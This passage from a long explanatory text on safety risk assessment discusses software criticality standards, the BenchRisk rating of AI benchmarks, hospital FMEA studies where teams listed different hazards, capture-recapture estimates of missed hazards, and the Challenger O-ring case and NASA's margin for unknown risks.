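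The travel agency's email agent from the earlier example exposes a bigger gap. It controls no hardware and supplies no safety information, so a literal reading puts it in category 5, which requires no checks. Assessors could read "hardware" as "anything that can cause harm", but this would extend the standard beyond what its writers defined, and a military programme would need formal approval to do that.

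### Letting severity decide

DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, sets assurance levels by the severity of a failure's effects. Software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophic condition is level A. Levels B, C and D cover hazardous, major and minor conditions, and level E covers software with no safety effect. At higher levels, developers must meet more objectives, such as more thorough testing, and have more of them independently verified. Nobody has to estimate how often the software will fail. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's explanation that it gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because the available methods did not produce results "in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini had quoted a very similar passage from the standard's predecessors.

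Under the 2015 amendment to IEC 62304, the international standard for medical-device software, manufacturers assign a safety class by assuming that the probability of a software failure is 1, and they may count only protections outside the software as reducing the risk. For example, if an infusion pump's software could deliver a fatal overdose but a mechanical limiter reduces the risk to an acceptable level, the software can go in class A, the least demanding. Without such protection, it goes in class C, the most demanding.

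Nobody expects the pump's software to fail every time, but assuming it will stops manufacturers from using a failure rate they can't support to justify a lower class. The drawback is that a fault that occurs weekly gets the same treatment as one that would occur once a century if the harm is the same.

### BenchRisk

The BenchRisk project applies a similar assumption to AI benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions that developers use to compare models. It rates the risk that a benchmark will mislead someone who relies on it, for example when deciding whether a model is safe to deploy. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways they can fail and 196 mitigations. They adapted their severity levels from MIL-STD-882E.

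Every failure mode starts with a likelihood of 1.0, and a benchmark earns points only for mitigations that reduce the risk. One failure mode is that developers can tune their models to the benchmark by running it as often as they like. Its severity is 0.8, so the initial risk is 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8. AILuminate, a safety benchmark, restricts such runs, and the assessors judged that this cuts the likelihood by 70%. The remaining risk is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so AILuminate earns the difference, 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, has no such restriction and earns no points for this failure mode. A second mitigation would reduce the likelihood left by the first, so two mitigations that each halve the likelihood would leave a quarter of it.

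McGregor and colleagues found that every benchmark had significant risk on at least one of five dimensions. Most did badly on longevity, which is whether a benchmark stays reliable over time. Academic authors usually publish their questions so that others can replicate the results, but developers can then train on the questions.

The starting value of 1.0 puts the burden of proof on the benchmark's authors, but the later numbers come from judgement. The 70% is an expert estimate, and multiplying it by a severity of 0.8 assumes that both numbers show magnitude as well as order. When five of the paper's authors separately checked one benchmark for the 196 mitigations, all five agreed on 117. Three of the benchmarks, including AILuminate, which ranked first, share authors with BenchRisk.

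The evidence for mitigations may also get weaker. The first scores were based on public documents, but McGregor and colleagues plan to let benchmark authors score themselves without supplying evidence. They argue that a direct statement is no weaker than the same claim in the benchmark authors' paper. That may be true, but outsiders can check a published paper for contradictions.

BenchRisk also has a catch-all entry for failure modes that a benchmark's authors overlooked. Authors can earn points on it by adopting practices that help peer reviewers find new problems. Even so, a perfect score would mean only that the authors had dealt with every known risk.

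### Does rigor show that failures are rare?

An obvious objection to all these schemes is that careful development doesn't prove a low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has met its reliability target in all *n* past projects. For an observer who began with no opinion about the method, the probability that the next project succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight successes out of eight, the next project still has a 10% chance of missing its target. Even this estimate is generous, since it assumes that the projects are similar and that somebody confirmed each success. Confirming a target of one failure in a billion hours would take the very testing that nobody can do. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that a good method supports "only modest claims".

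The Department of Defense describes its software criticality matrix as "not an assessment of risk" and uses it to decide how much checking the software needs. The checks may reduce the likelihood of an accident, but the matrix doesn't measure by how much. This is a good defence of using the matrix to screen software. It is less convincing when an official later has to accept the remaining risk and may treat a completed list of checks as evidence that failures are rare.

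One way to limit that mistake is to cap the reliability that anyone can claim for software. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft guidance for UK nuclear plants that would not let anyone assume safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the 3/*n* rule, about 30,000 trials without a failure would support that figure, and running that many is feasible for some systems. Any further safety has to come from separate protections.

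Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that assessors should treat their confidence in dependability claims formally. Even a small doubt about a claim can greatly raise the estimated chance of failure. If an expert is 99% sure that software fails at most once in 10,000 demands, the remaining 1% could, in the worst case, mean that it always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand could then be just over 1%, about a hundred times the claimed figure.

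The difficulty of proving very low failure rates should not deter engineers from measuring higher ones. Ashmore (2014) shows in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, and warns that engineers who merely follow a standard in that case may miss chances to reduce risk.

These schemes give some protection against unlisted hazards, because the required checks apply to a whole software function. Engineers who test the chlorine agent thoroughly because of the overdose hazard may discover that it stops dosing when a sensor sends a blank reading, even if nobody had listed that hazard. But engineers choose the level of checking based on the hazards they already know, so if nobody realises that a function can cause harm, it goes in category 5 and gets no safety testing.

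## Hospital teams that listed different hazards

Hospital researchers have tested how reliably people notice hazards by asking separate teams to analyse the same process and comparing their lists. Most of these teams used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method that aerospace and car manufacturers have used widely and that hospitals took up in the early 1990s. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, asks them to do an FMEA or a similar study every year.

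### From a flowchart to a score

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes five steps. The hospital picks a high-risk process, then recruits a team from several professions. The team draws the process as a flowchart and asks how each part could fail, why, and what would happen to the patient. It then scores each failure for severity, probability and detectability, usually from 1 to 10. A high detectability score means staff would probably not notice the failure in time. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number, which runs from 1 to 1,000. Finally, the team recommends changes, normally starting with the failures that have the highest numbers.

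*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) describes an FMEA of lung radiotherapy at a UK cancer centre. The failure with the highest number was coaching a patient's breathing during a scan when the patient didn't need it, which enlarges the area that gets radiation. It scored 5 for severity, 8 for probability and 10 for detectability, which multiply to 400. Treating the wrong patient scored 10, 2 and 2, which multiply to 40. The lower number makes some sense, because staff check identities and would probably catch the mistake, but it is hard to believe that unnecessary coaching deserves ten times the attention.

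Gilmore and Rowbottom also tried subtracting 1 from each of the three scores, so that each fits in a single digit, and writing the results side by side as a code. Coaching becomes 479 and the wrong patient becomes 911. Sorting by this code ranks the failures by severity first, and only four of the ten failures with the highest risk priority numbers stay in the top ten.

### What multiplication does to the scores

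The scores are ordinal, so multiplying them has the same problems as any arithmetic on ranks. Shebl and colleagues describe several of these problems, drawing on an earlier critique by Bowles. Three scores from 1 to 10 can produce only 120 distinct products, so 88% of the range from 1 to 1,000 is empty. The largest product is 1,000 and the next is 900. There are 24 different combinations of scores that give a product of 60.

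Two failures with the same number can also be very different. Severity, probability and detectability scores of 3, 8 and 8 multiply to 192, and so do scores of 8, 3 and 8. Adding one point of severity raises the first number to 256 but the second only to 216, because the extra point adds the product of the other two scores, which is 64 in the first case and 24 in the second.

The scores don't rise in proportion to the probability of a failure, the chance that nobody catches it, or the harm it does, so multiplying them doesn't give an expected loss, as multiplying the real quantities would. On the scale that Shebl (2010) gave to hospital teams in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, a probability score of 3 means about 1 event in 15,000 and a score of 8 means about 1 in 8. One of the two failures that tie at 192 is therefore nearly 1,900 times as likely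 as the other. A five-point difference in severity cancels that out, though nobody on the team decided that it should.

A hospital might reply that it only wants a rough order for working through the list. That would be reasonable if another competent team would list roughly the same hazards in roughly the same order.

### Two teams, two antibiotics

Shebl tested this at two large teaching hospitals in one English National Health Service trust. The topic was vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that hospitals give by drip. Too little leaves the infection untreated, and too much can damage the kidneys or hearing, so staff monitor the level in the patient's blood and adjust the dose.

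Fourteen staff volunteered and formed two teams of seven, each with at least one senior doctor, a nurse and a pharmacist. The teams had the same ground rules, scoring scales and start and end points for their flowcharts, and each met four times for 90 minutes. Their flowcharts were similar. Both covered prescribing, giving and monitoring the drugs, but the team with a laboratory manager made laboratory analysis a separate step, and the team with four pharmacists included two pharmacy reviews.

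Each team then listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. Shebl reports this as 17% of the 100 entries, which slightly understates the agreement because each shared failure was entered twice. About a third of each team's list matched the other's. The two teams gave different risk priority numbers to all 17 shared failures.

| | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of risk priority numbers | 12 to 168 | 32 to 576 |
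| Wrong patient gets the drug | 12 | 168 |
| Dose given at the wrong time | 100 | 576 |
| Failures scoring 168 or more | 3 | 34 |

The two teams' top fives had no failure in common, which harsher scoring by team 2 across the board would not by itself explain. A fixed cut-off makes the disagreement worse. A hospital that acted on every failure scoring at least 168 would have fixed 3 problems if it had recruited the first team and 34 if it had recruited the second.

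This comparison covered only one pair of teams, with different members, so it can't establish how much hospital FMEAs usually vary. A later study, *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety* (Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake, 2021), found much better agreement between the lists of two teams that analysed how a Sri Lankan hospital dispenses medicines to outpatients. One team listed 48 failures and the other 42, and 69 of those 90 entries had a match, compared with about 34 of 100 for the antibiotic teams.

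The Sri Lankan teams were all pharmacists from the same department who had attended the same medication safety workshop five months earlier, which probably helped them think of the same hazards. Their scores still differed. One team gave copying the wrong dose onto a label a score of 36 out of 100, and the other gave it 6.

### Checking the lists against incident reports

Agreement between teams doesn't show that either list is complete, so Shebl and colleagues also compared the antibiotic lists with outside evidence. They first asked 56 other staff to comment, and three replied, all of them consultants. One consultant named failures that were missing from the first team's list, such as not checking for allergies. In this consultant's experience, the most common failure was doctors interpreting a blood level without checking the time between the dose and the blood sample. The second team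 had a similar failure in its top five.

The researchers then searched the trust's incident database for January 2006 to January 2009. They found 52 reports involving the two drugs, of which 22 fitted the scope of the FMEA. Thirteen of the 22 were of types the teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses, and in two the doctor had prescribed the wrong route for getting the drug into the body.

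Neither list included omitted doses, the most frequently reported kind of incident. In the grid of knowns and unknowns, they were an unknown known, because staff in the same trust were reporting them. That classification is slightly harsh on the teams, since both had listed failures that could easily lead to a missed dose, such as the drug being out of stock or the nurse not hearing about a new prescription. Whether omitted doses count as unlisted depends on how closely a listed failure has to match the incident.

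Gilmore and Rowbottom's radiotherapy FMEA did about as well. The team had identified 36 failures. Staff had reported 38 relevant incidents over two years, and 13 of these matched nothing on the team's list. Nine of the 13 were delays or problems with appointment times. Another was a software fault that the manufacturer considered rare and unpredictable, the closest example of an unknown unknown in these studies.

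The antibiotic teams' scores had little relation to the incident reports. Staff had classed the matching incidents as causing no harm or minor harm, but the teams mostly rated the severity of those failures 5 to 7 out of 10. In Shebl's thesis, the correlation between the two sets of ratings is −0.17 for severity and −0.09 for probability, and neither differs significantly from zero. The 2012 paper instead gives 0.42 and 0.77, which appear to be the p-values. Each correlation is based on at most a couple of dozen comparisons.

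The severity gap has an innocent explanation. The person reporting an incident has seen what happened to the patient, but an FMEA team has to imagine the outcome and may imagine a severe one.

The probability gap is even less damning, because staff report so few errors. Both teams thought that doctors prescribed a wrong dose about once a week, while the database had only two such reports in three years. But Shebl and colleagues cite a study in which voluntary reports picked up only 1% of prescribing errors. At that rate, two reports would stand for about 200 errors, or slightly more than one a week, which is close to the teams' estimate.

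Comparing the teams avoids this problem. Team 1 thought a dose was given at the wrong time once every six months to a year, and team 2 thought it happened every three or four days. They worked in the same trust under the same policies, so at least one estimate was badly wrong, but neither team had the frequency data to tell which.

### Two workshops at a warfarin service

Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, compared two methods instead of two teams using one method. The setting was a London service where pharmacists manage patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots and needs regular blood tests. Two groups each had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. One group spent two hours on structured what-if questions. The other spent six hours, including lunch, on a healthcare version of FMEA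 that rates failures with a five-by-five risk matrix. Both worked on the same day, from the same diagram of tasks and with the same facilitators.

| | What-if workshop | FMEA workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards listed | 61 | 72 |
| Exact match on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partial match | 11 | 14 |
| No match | 33 | 42 |

The two lists' counts of exact matches differ by one because an entry on one list sometimes covered two on the other. Even counting partial matches, fewer than half of the entries on each list had a counterpart on the other. Matching was partly subjective, and the two researchers who did it agreed only moderately at first, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

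Serious hazards were no more likely than other hazards to appear on both lists. The FMEA group gave 12 hazards the highest risk rating and marked them for further analysis. None of these had an exact match on the what-if list, and seven, including writing down the wrong dose, had no match at all. Yet when asked, nine of the ten participants said the workshop had identified the most serious hazards in the patients' care.

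This comparison can't show whether the lists differed because of the method, the people or the time. The FMEA group had three times as long, and Shebl's result suggests that changing the people could be enough to produce a different list, even with the same method. The shared facilitators, if they had any effect, probably made the lists more alike.

Both lists also had little in common with the findings of earlier investigations of the service. Analyses of past incidents had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a central problem, but this was largely missing from both workshops. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the clinics take blood. The FMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but "parked" the general issue because it didn't fit the structure, and recorded only the narrower failure to explain a new dose.

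Potts and colleagues attribute much of this to scope. The task diagram covered what the service directly controlled, while the most serious risks seemed to arise as patients moved between organisations. Both groups worked from that diagram, so a third workshop using it might well have missed the same risks.

### Estimating what both teams missed

The overlap between two lists can give a rough idea of how many hazards are on neither. Ecologists developed the method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, then catch a second batch and count how many are already marked. Health researchers use it too. *No one data source captures all*, for example, uses it to estimate how many maternal deaths two reporting systems both missed.

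Suppose team 1 lists *n*₁ hazards, team 2 lists *n*₂, and *m* are on both lists. Team 2 has then found a fraction *m*/*n*₁ of team 1's hazards. If it found the same fraction of all *N* hazards, then *n*₂/*N* = *m*/*n*₁, and so

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

For example, if the two warfarin workshops had 30 hazards in common, the estimated total would be 61 × 72 / 30, or about 146. The two lists together would contain 61 + 72 − 30 = 103 different hazards, leaving about 43 that neither workshop listed.

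Thirty is a generous count because it treats every partial match on the FMEA list as a full one. The answer changes a lot with stricter matching.

| Treatment of partial matches | Shared | Estimated total | On at least one list | On neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as full matches | 30 | 146 | 103 | 43 |
| Count as half | About 23 | 191 | 110 | 81 |
| Don't count | 17 | 258 | 116 | 142 |

Potts and colleagues counted each partial match as half a match and estimated a total of 190 hazards. They used Chapman's version of the formula, (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, which reduces bias in small samples. *Hepatitis A surveillance* gives a formula for this version's 95% confidence interval. With 23 shared hazards, the interval is about 140 to 235. It accounts for chance but not for matching errors or for failures of the method's assumptions.

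The most doubtful assumption is that every hazard is equally easy to find. Suppose a process has 100 obvious hazards, each with a 50% chance of being listed by a given team, and 100 obscure ones, each with a 5% chance. On average each team lists 55 hazards, and about 25 are on both lists, nearly all of them obvious. The formula then estimates a total of about 120 hazards instead of 200, and about 35 missed by both teams instead of about 115. The estimates are too low because the overlap mostly reflects how often teams find obvious hazards, and the formula applies that rate to the obscure ones as well.

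Disease counts have the same problem. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* uses an estimator that gives only a lower bound, because the researchers expected doctors to miss milder cases of whooping cough in older patients. The hazard estimate entirely excludes any hazard that no team could have listed, perhaps because it lay outside the task diagram.

The formula also assumes that the lists are independent. If the teams think alike, they share more hazards and the estimated total falls. The Sri Lankan pharmacists' lists of 48 and 42 failures had about 35 in common, which implies a total of about 58, with only three missing from both lists. It seems more likely that pharmacists from one department overlook the same failures.

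The estimate could also be too high. If two groups describe the same hazard in different words and nobody notices, the overlap looks too small, which raises the estimate. The same happens if different methods steer the teams towards different hazards, as the what-if questions and the FMEA may have done. The true number could therefore be above or below 190, though obscure hazards are a reason to expect many more than the formula estimates.

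More lists would help. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of disease counts, recommends at least three sources, because dependence between sources can't be detected with only two. Software engineers use capture-recapture to decide when to stop inspecting a document for defects, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) states that a suitable estimate needs at least four inspectors. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method to put an upper limit on the chance that an AI system's next output contains a kind of failure that testers haven't seen.

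A clinic can use an estimate of the number of missing hazards to decide whether to keep looking, but even a good estimate doesn't show what those hazards are or how severe they might be.

### What a second list adds

The what-if list omitted 42 hazards that another group from the same institutions found on the same day, and that group's list omitted 33 hazards that were on the what-if list. A manager who had only one list and assumed it was complete would have dismissed the hazards that only the other group found.

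A hazard's absence from a list is still some evidence that it isn't real. If the total was about 190, each workshop found roughly a third of the hazards. Suppose a reviewer thinks a particular hazard has a 50% chance of being real, and that a team would list it a third of the time if it were real and never otherwise. Its absence from one list should lower the reviewer's probability to 40%, and its absence from a second, independent list should lower it to about 31%. That is still too high to rule the hazard out, and the probability would fall less for an obscure hazard.

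Together, the two warfarin lists contain about 110 hazards, or 58% of the estimated total. The what-if list alone contains 32%, and the FMEA list alone contains 38%. These exercises take a fairly modest amount of staff time. Each of Shebl's teams spent about 42 person-hours in meetings, and the whole radiotherapy exercise took 29.5 hours of staff time, partly because one physicist drafted the flowchart and listed most of the failures in advance.

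A different kind of source may add more to a hazard list than another workshop would. Gilmore and Rowbottom added four failures to their list after reading the incident reports, and earlier investigations of the warfarin service had already found the communication problems that both workshops largely missed. Potts and colleagues recommend using several methods, some to anticipate failures and some to review past ones.

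Shebl and colleagues would keep the team discussions but give the scores much less weight. They see no need to turn potential failures into numbers, and worry that a team may try to lower its risk priority numbers instead of making patients safer. Potts and colleagues also suggest that teams write down issues that seem out of scope and review them regularly, in case the scope needs to change. Had the FMEA group done this, it would have kept a record of its worry about whether patients understood their treatment.

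## The Space Shuttle's critical items list and NASA's allowance for unknown risks

Unlike the hospital teams, who left out hazards that their own colleagues were reporting, NASA's engineers had listed the hazard that destroyed the Space Shuttle Challenger and killed its crew of seven in January 1986. They had put it in the top category three years before the accident.

### Sorting parts by the worst case

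NASA's contractors carried out an FMEA on the Shuttle's flight hardware. For each way a part could fail, they worked out the worst possible effect and chose a criticality category based only on that effect. Unlike the hospital teams, they didn't score probability.

| Category | Worst effect of a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | Loss of life or vehicle |
| 1R | Loss of life or vehicle, if the backup fails too |
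| 2 | Loss of the mission |
| 2R | Loss of the mission, if the backup fails too |
| 3 | Anything else |

Parts in the first four categories made up the critical items list. According to the National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988), these parts fell short of NASA's design rules, chiefly the rule that equipment must be "fail-safe", meaning the crew can still end the mission safely after a failure. Engineers had to redesign each part or, if that wasn't feasible, request a waiver. They supported the request with a "retention rationale", a written case for keeping the part, based on its design, tests, inspections and failure history.

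NASA excluded software and the Shuttle's main structure from the FMEA, so neither appeared on the critical items list, though separate hazard analyses could cover them. NASA staff told the council that the agency had decided early in the Apollo programme not to base decisions on numerical probabilities and had kept to that policy since.

### The booster joint

Two solid-fuel boosters helped launch the Shuttle. Each was a stack of steel segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint. The second ring was a backup. If both failed, burning gas could escape and destroy the vehicle.

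The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected pressure inside the booster to close the joint more tightly. A 1977 test showed that pressure opened it instead. Thiokol's engineers doubted that this mattered much, but engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center called the company's position "completely unacceptable" in a 1979 memo. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in 1986, found no record of a reply.

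In November 1980 NASA put the joint in category 1R, which implied a working backup. But the engineers who wrote the entry admitted that nobody knew whether the second ring would seal if the first failed after pressure had passed about 40% of its maximum. Further tests persuaded Marshall's managers that they could not rely on the second ring, and in December 1982 they moved the joint to category 1. A senior official at headquarters signed a waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two managers told the commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but the official denied this.

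The case for the waiver was one-sided. The National Research Council found that the case cited a run of firings without leaks and 1,076 successful tests of joints on an older rocket, the Titan III. It left out important differences between the two designs, a failure in a burst test, and the damage that hot gas had done to an O-ring on the Shuttle's second flight, and nobody updated it as more damage appeared.

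The new category also changed few people's views of the joint. The manager who ran the Shuttle programme at the time told the commission that he still expected the second ring to work in most cases. Much of the paperwork still listed the joint as 1R, and the commission found one tracking system that did so five weeks after the accident.

Inspectors found damage in only one of these joints over the first nine flights, but they found it on more than half of the flights from the tenth onwards. Thiokol calculated that hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing. Managers accepted the difference as a safety margin.

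A flight in April 1985 then contradicted the calculation. In a similar joint at a booster's nozzle, the first ring lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and gas damaged the second ring too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded with a "launch constraint", a formal bar on launching until engineers had fixed the problem or justified flying with it. He applied it only to the nozzle joint, although the safety case for the joints between segments depended on similar reasoning. He then waived the constraint for every later flight, including Challenger's last.

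NASA had some useful frequency data by then. On the evening before Challenger's launch, with very cold weather forecast, managers looked at the temperatures of only the flights that had suffered O-ring damage and saw no link between temperature and damage. When the Presidential Commission included the undamaged flights, it found that damage was more common at lower temperatures.

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with damage to joints between segments |
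|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

Challenger launched with a joint temperature of about 31°F. Hot gas escaped through a joint in the right booster, and the commission found no evidence that any other part of the Shuttle had contributed.

The engineers had identified the right part and the right consequence, but the rating led only to a request for a waiver and then had no further effect on whether the Shuttle flew. Because the scale measured only severity, new damage could not raise the joint's rating once it was in category 1, the top category. Managers had to learn of the mounting evidence about likelihood some other way.

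### Thousands of items at the top

The joint was one of many critical items. The National Research Council counted 2,369 items that were in categories 1 and 1R before the accident. Afterward, NASA repeated the whole analysis under stricter rules, which covered individual components and pressure vessels, and the estimate rose to 4,686. In the main engines' pumps and turbines alone, the number rose from 8 to 67.

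NASA's instructions gave all these items equal treatment. Managers defended this by saying that every item could, by definition, cause a catastrophe. The council replied that some items were extremely unlikely to fail, and that many failures would rarely lead to the worst case. Before the accident, 56 category 1 failures had occurred on the orbiter, the part of the Shuttle that carried the crew, without causing any of the predicted disasters. The council also noted that analysts of a modern nuclear plant typically find several million sequences of events that could melt the core, but that five to ten of them account for 90% of the risk. Senior managers who spread their attention evenly over thousands of items have less for the few that matter most.

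An appendix to the review uses invented figures to show how the categories can mislead. It multiplies the chance that a part fails, the chance that its backup also fails, and the chance that the worst outcome follows.

| | Part fails | Backup fails too | Worst outcome follows | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 item | 0.001 | 1 (no backup) | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Category 1R item | 0.01 | 0.0595 | 1 | 0.000595 |

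The backup in the second row is out of action 1% of the time, because crews check it only every third flight, and it fails 5% of the time when it is available. The chance that it doesn't work is therefore 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0595. The 1R item is about 60 times as dangerous as the category 1 item, though 1R is nominally the less dangerous category.

NASA's first attempt at a ranking used words such as "likely" and "unlikely". The council criticised this because two engineers could mean different things by the same word. The words also cannot show whether a failure that is likely to happen but unlikely to end in disaster is a greater risk than one with the opposite ratings. With the council's illustrative numbers, the probability of disaster is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 for the first failure and 0.00001 × 0.5 = 0.000005 for the second, a twentyfold difference.

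The managers' position had some merit, however. If NASA had ordered its items by judged probability in 1983, the joint might well have ranked near the bottom. The official who signed the waiver told the Presidential Commission that people in the programme saw the boosters as "one of the least worrisome things we had". Ranking by probability would have helped only if somebody had checked the estimate against the erosion data. The council did ask for such a check, requesting a written justification for each probability that covered the unfavourable evidence as well.

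### How likely was the loss of a Shuttle?

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on a given flight ranged from roughly 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 270 years and expected to lose only one.

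Formal estimates varied widely too. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2016), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, list several.

| Date | Basis | Chance of losing the crew, per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | A similar approach with more use of data | About 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | NASA's first in-house probabilistic risk assessment, limited in scope | 1 in 131 |
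| 1998 | An unpublished analysis similar to that of 1995 | 1 in 234 |
| 2003 to 2010 | Full-scope probabilistic risk assessments | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

NASA's analysts later applied the full-scope model, including what they had learned from both Shuttle accidents, to the design of each earlier flight. They estimated the risk for the first flight, in 1981, at about 1 in 12. The 1982 estimate was therefore too low by a factor of 80 to 800, and even the 1983 estimate by a factor of three.

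A risk of 1 in 12 per flight, or 8.3%, is consistent with the 24 successful flights before Challenger. By the 3/*n* rule, 24 flights without a loss can't rule out a risk as high as about 12% per flight. Those flights had made people confident, but they were weak evidence that the risk was low.

The redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%, but the risk later rose by about 80% because more debris hit the orbiter after NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external fuel tank. In 2003 a piece of foam fatally damaged Columbia, and the changes that followed cut the risk by about 35%.

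Benjamin and colleagues recalculated the early risk as if neither accident had happened, to find how much of it people had failed to appreciate. The figure for the first flight fell from 1 in 12 to 1 in 42, so the full risk was about 3.5 times what a detailed assessment would have found without the lessons of the accidents. Just before Challenger's last flight, the ratio was about five.

Both the Challenger and Columbia accidents involved listed hazards. Engineers knew that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the orbiter, but they underestimated both risks. Benjamin and colleagues call such risks "underappreciated" and group them with "unknown" ones. The Shuttle's factor of five therefore mostly measures how much people underestimated hazards they had already found, and it offers little direct evidence about hazards they never thought of.

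### Adding a margin

Engineers keep a reserve of money, time and weight because projects tend to need more of each than planned. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, NASA's outside safety advisers, was among those who pressed the agency to allow for the gap between known and actual risk. NASA (2013) responded with a "safety performance margin". In its 2014 annual report, the panel repeated the warning for NASA's next rocket and crew capsule, whose actual risk on early flights could be well above the calculated figure.

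NASA sets a threshold, the highest total risk it will tolerate when a system enters service. It reserves part of that threshold as a margin for unknown and underappreciated risks, and the calculated risk cannot exceed the remainder. If the unknown and underappreciated risks are *r* times the calculated risk *K*, the total is *K* × (1 + *r*), so *K* can be at most the threshold divided by 1 + *r*.

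Benjamin and colleagues suggest values of *r* for different kinds of project. The last column applies them to an illustrative threshold of 1 in 100.

| *r* | Features of the project | Highest calculated risk allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights, or other operating cycles, of the same or an equivalent system, with signs that the risk has levelled off | 1 in 100 |
| About 1 | New system, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule, inclusive management, no major new technology | 1 in 200 |
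| About 2 | Significant time pressure and new technology, but safety ahead of cost and schedule and inclusive management | 1 in 300 |
| About 4 | Significant time pressure and new technology, cost or schedule at least level with safety, hierarchical management | 1 in 500 |
| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, cost or schedule well ahead of safety, very hierarchical management, technology or scale well beyond experience | 1 in 1,000 |

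Tight coupling between parts, where one failure can quickly set off another, is also a reason for a larger margin. The early Shuttle belongs in the fourth row. Its first flight had a known risk of 1 in 42, or 2.4%, so the guideline gives a total risk of 2.4% × 5 = 12%. That is somewhat above the retrospective estimate of 8.3%, but much closer to it than 2.4% is. This comparison isn't an independent test of the guideline, because the fourth row is based mainly on the Shuttle.

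Nuclear accidents give some support for an allowance for unknown risks. The first large probabilistic study of US nuclear reactors predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. By the end of 2012, three accidents with core melting had occurred in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one in 5,000, four times the predicted rate. Two of the three, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, involved causes outside the study's scope. These two accidents are better evidence about unlisted hazards than the Shuttle's accidents, though there are only two of them.

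The allowance for unknown risks is meant to shrink as a system flies more. Among 15 launch systems that had flown at least five times, 28% of the first five launches failed, while the long-run failure rate for all 19 systems studied was about 7%. In the four systems that Benjamin and colleagues examined closely, the risk halved after about 40 flights because engineers removed each flaw after it appeared.

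### A system with no predecessors

The suggested margins account for what a good assessment misses, and they apply only if the calculated risk is consistent with results from similar systems that have long operating records and their own full-scope probabilistic assessments. A margin can't correct a poor assessment, such as NASA's 1982 estimate, which did not meet this condition. Multiplying 1 in 1,000 by five gives 1 in 200, and multiplying 1 in 10,000 by five gives 1 in 2,000. Both are still far below the retrospective estimate of 1 in 12.

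Even for rockets, the values of *r* are rough. Most of the older launchers had never had a probabilistic assessment, so Benjamin and colleagues inferred their known and unknown risks from launch records, and they acknowledge that other methods give quite different early failure rates. The row for *r* = 1 is based on the Delta rocket, although their analysis found almost no unknown risk in its early flights. They offer the figures to indicate typical size and recommend other estimates where those are more suitable.

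Using a ratio also assumes that known and unknown risks fall together. This is plausible when a fix is broad. After Columbia, NASA began to photograph the orbiter's surface in space to look for foam damage, and the same inspections could reveal damage from meteoroids. But a narrow fix can reduce the known risk alone. Suppose a system has a known risk of 2% and an unknown risk of 8%, and engineers halve the known risk by strengthening one valve. With *r* = 4, the estimate of the unknown risk falls from 8% to 4%, though the unknown hazards have not changed.

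For a system with no comparable predecessors, nobody can check the calculated risk against the record of similar systems or work out the ratio from past surprises. The true ratio could be well above nine. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, warn that the known causes of accidents can be a small fraction of the total, especially in new systems.

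The travel agency has a more basic problem with its email agent. Its assessors rated the passport hazard "possible", and an ordinal rating can't be multiplied by five. Moving every rating up one level would add a margin of unknown size. The agency could still consider the project features. If it is rushing to install an agent built on new technology, and nobody feels able to object, it has good reason to distrust a low rating and start with a small trial that it can stop.

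## Deriving hazards from how a system is controlled

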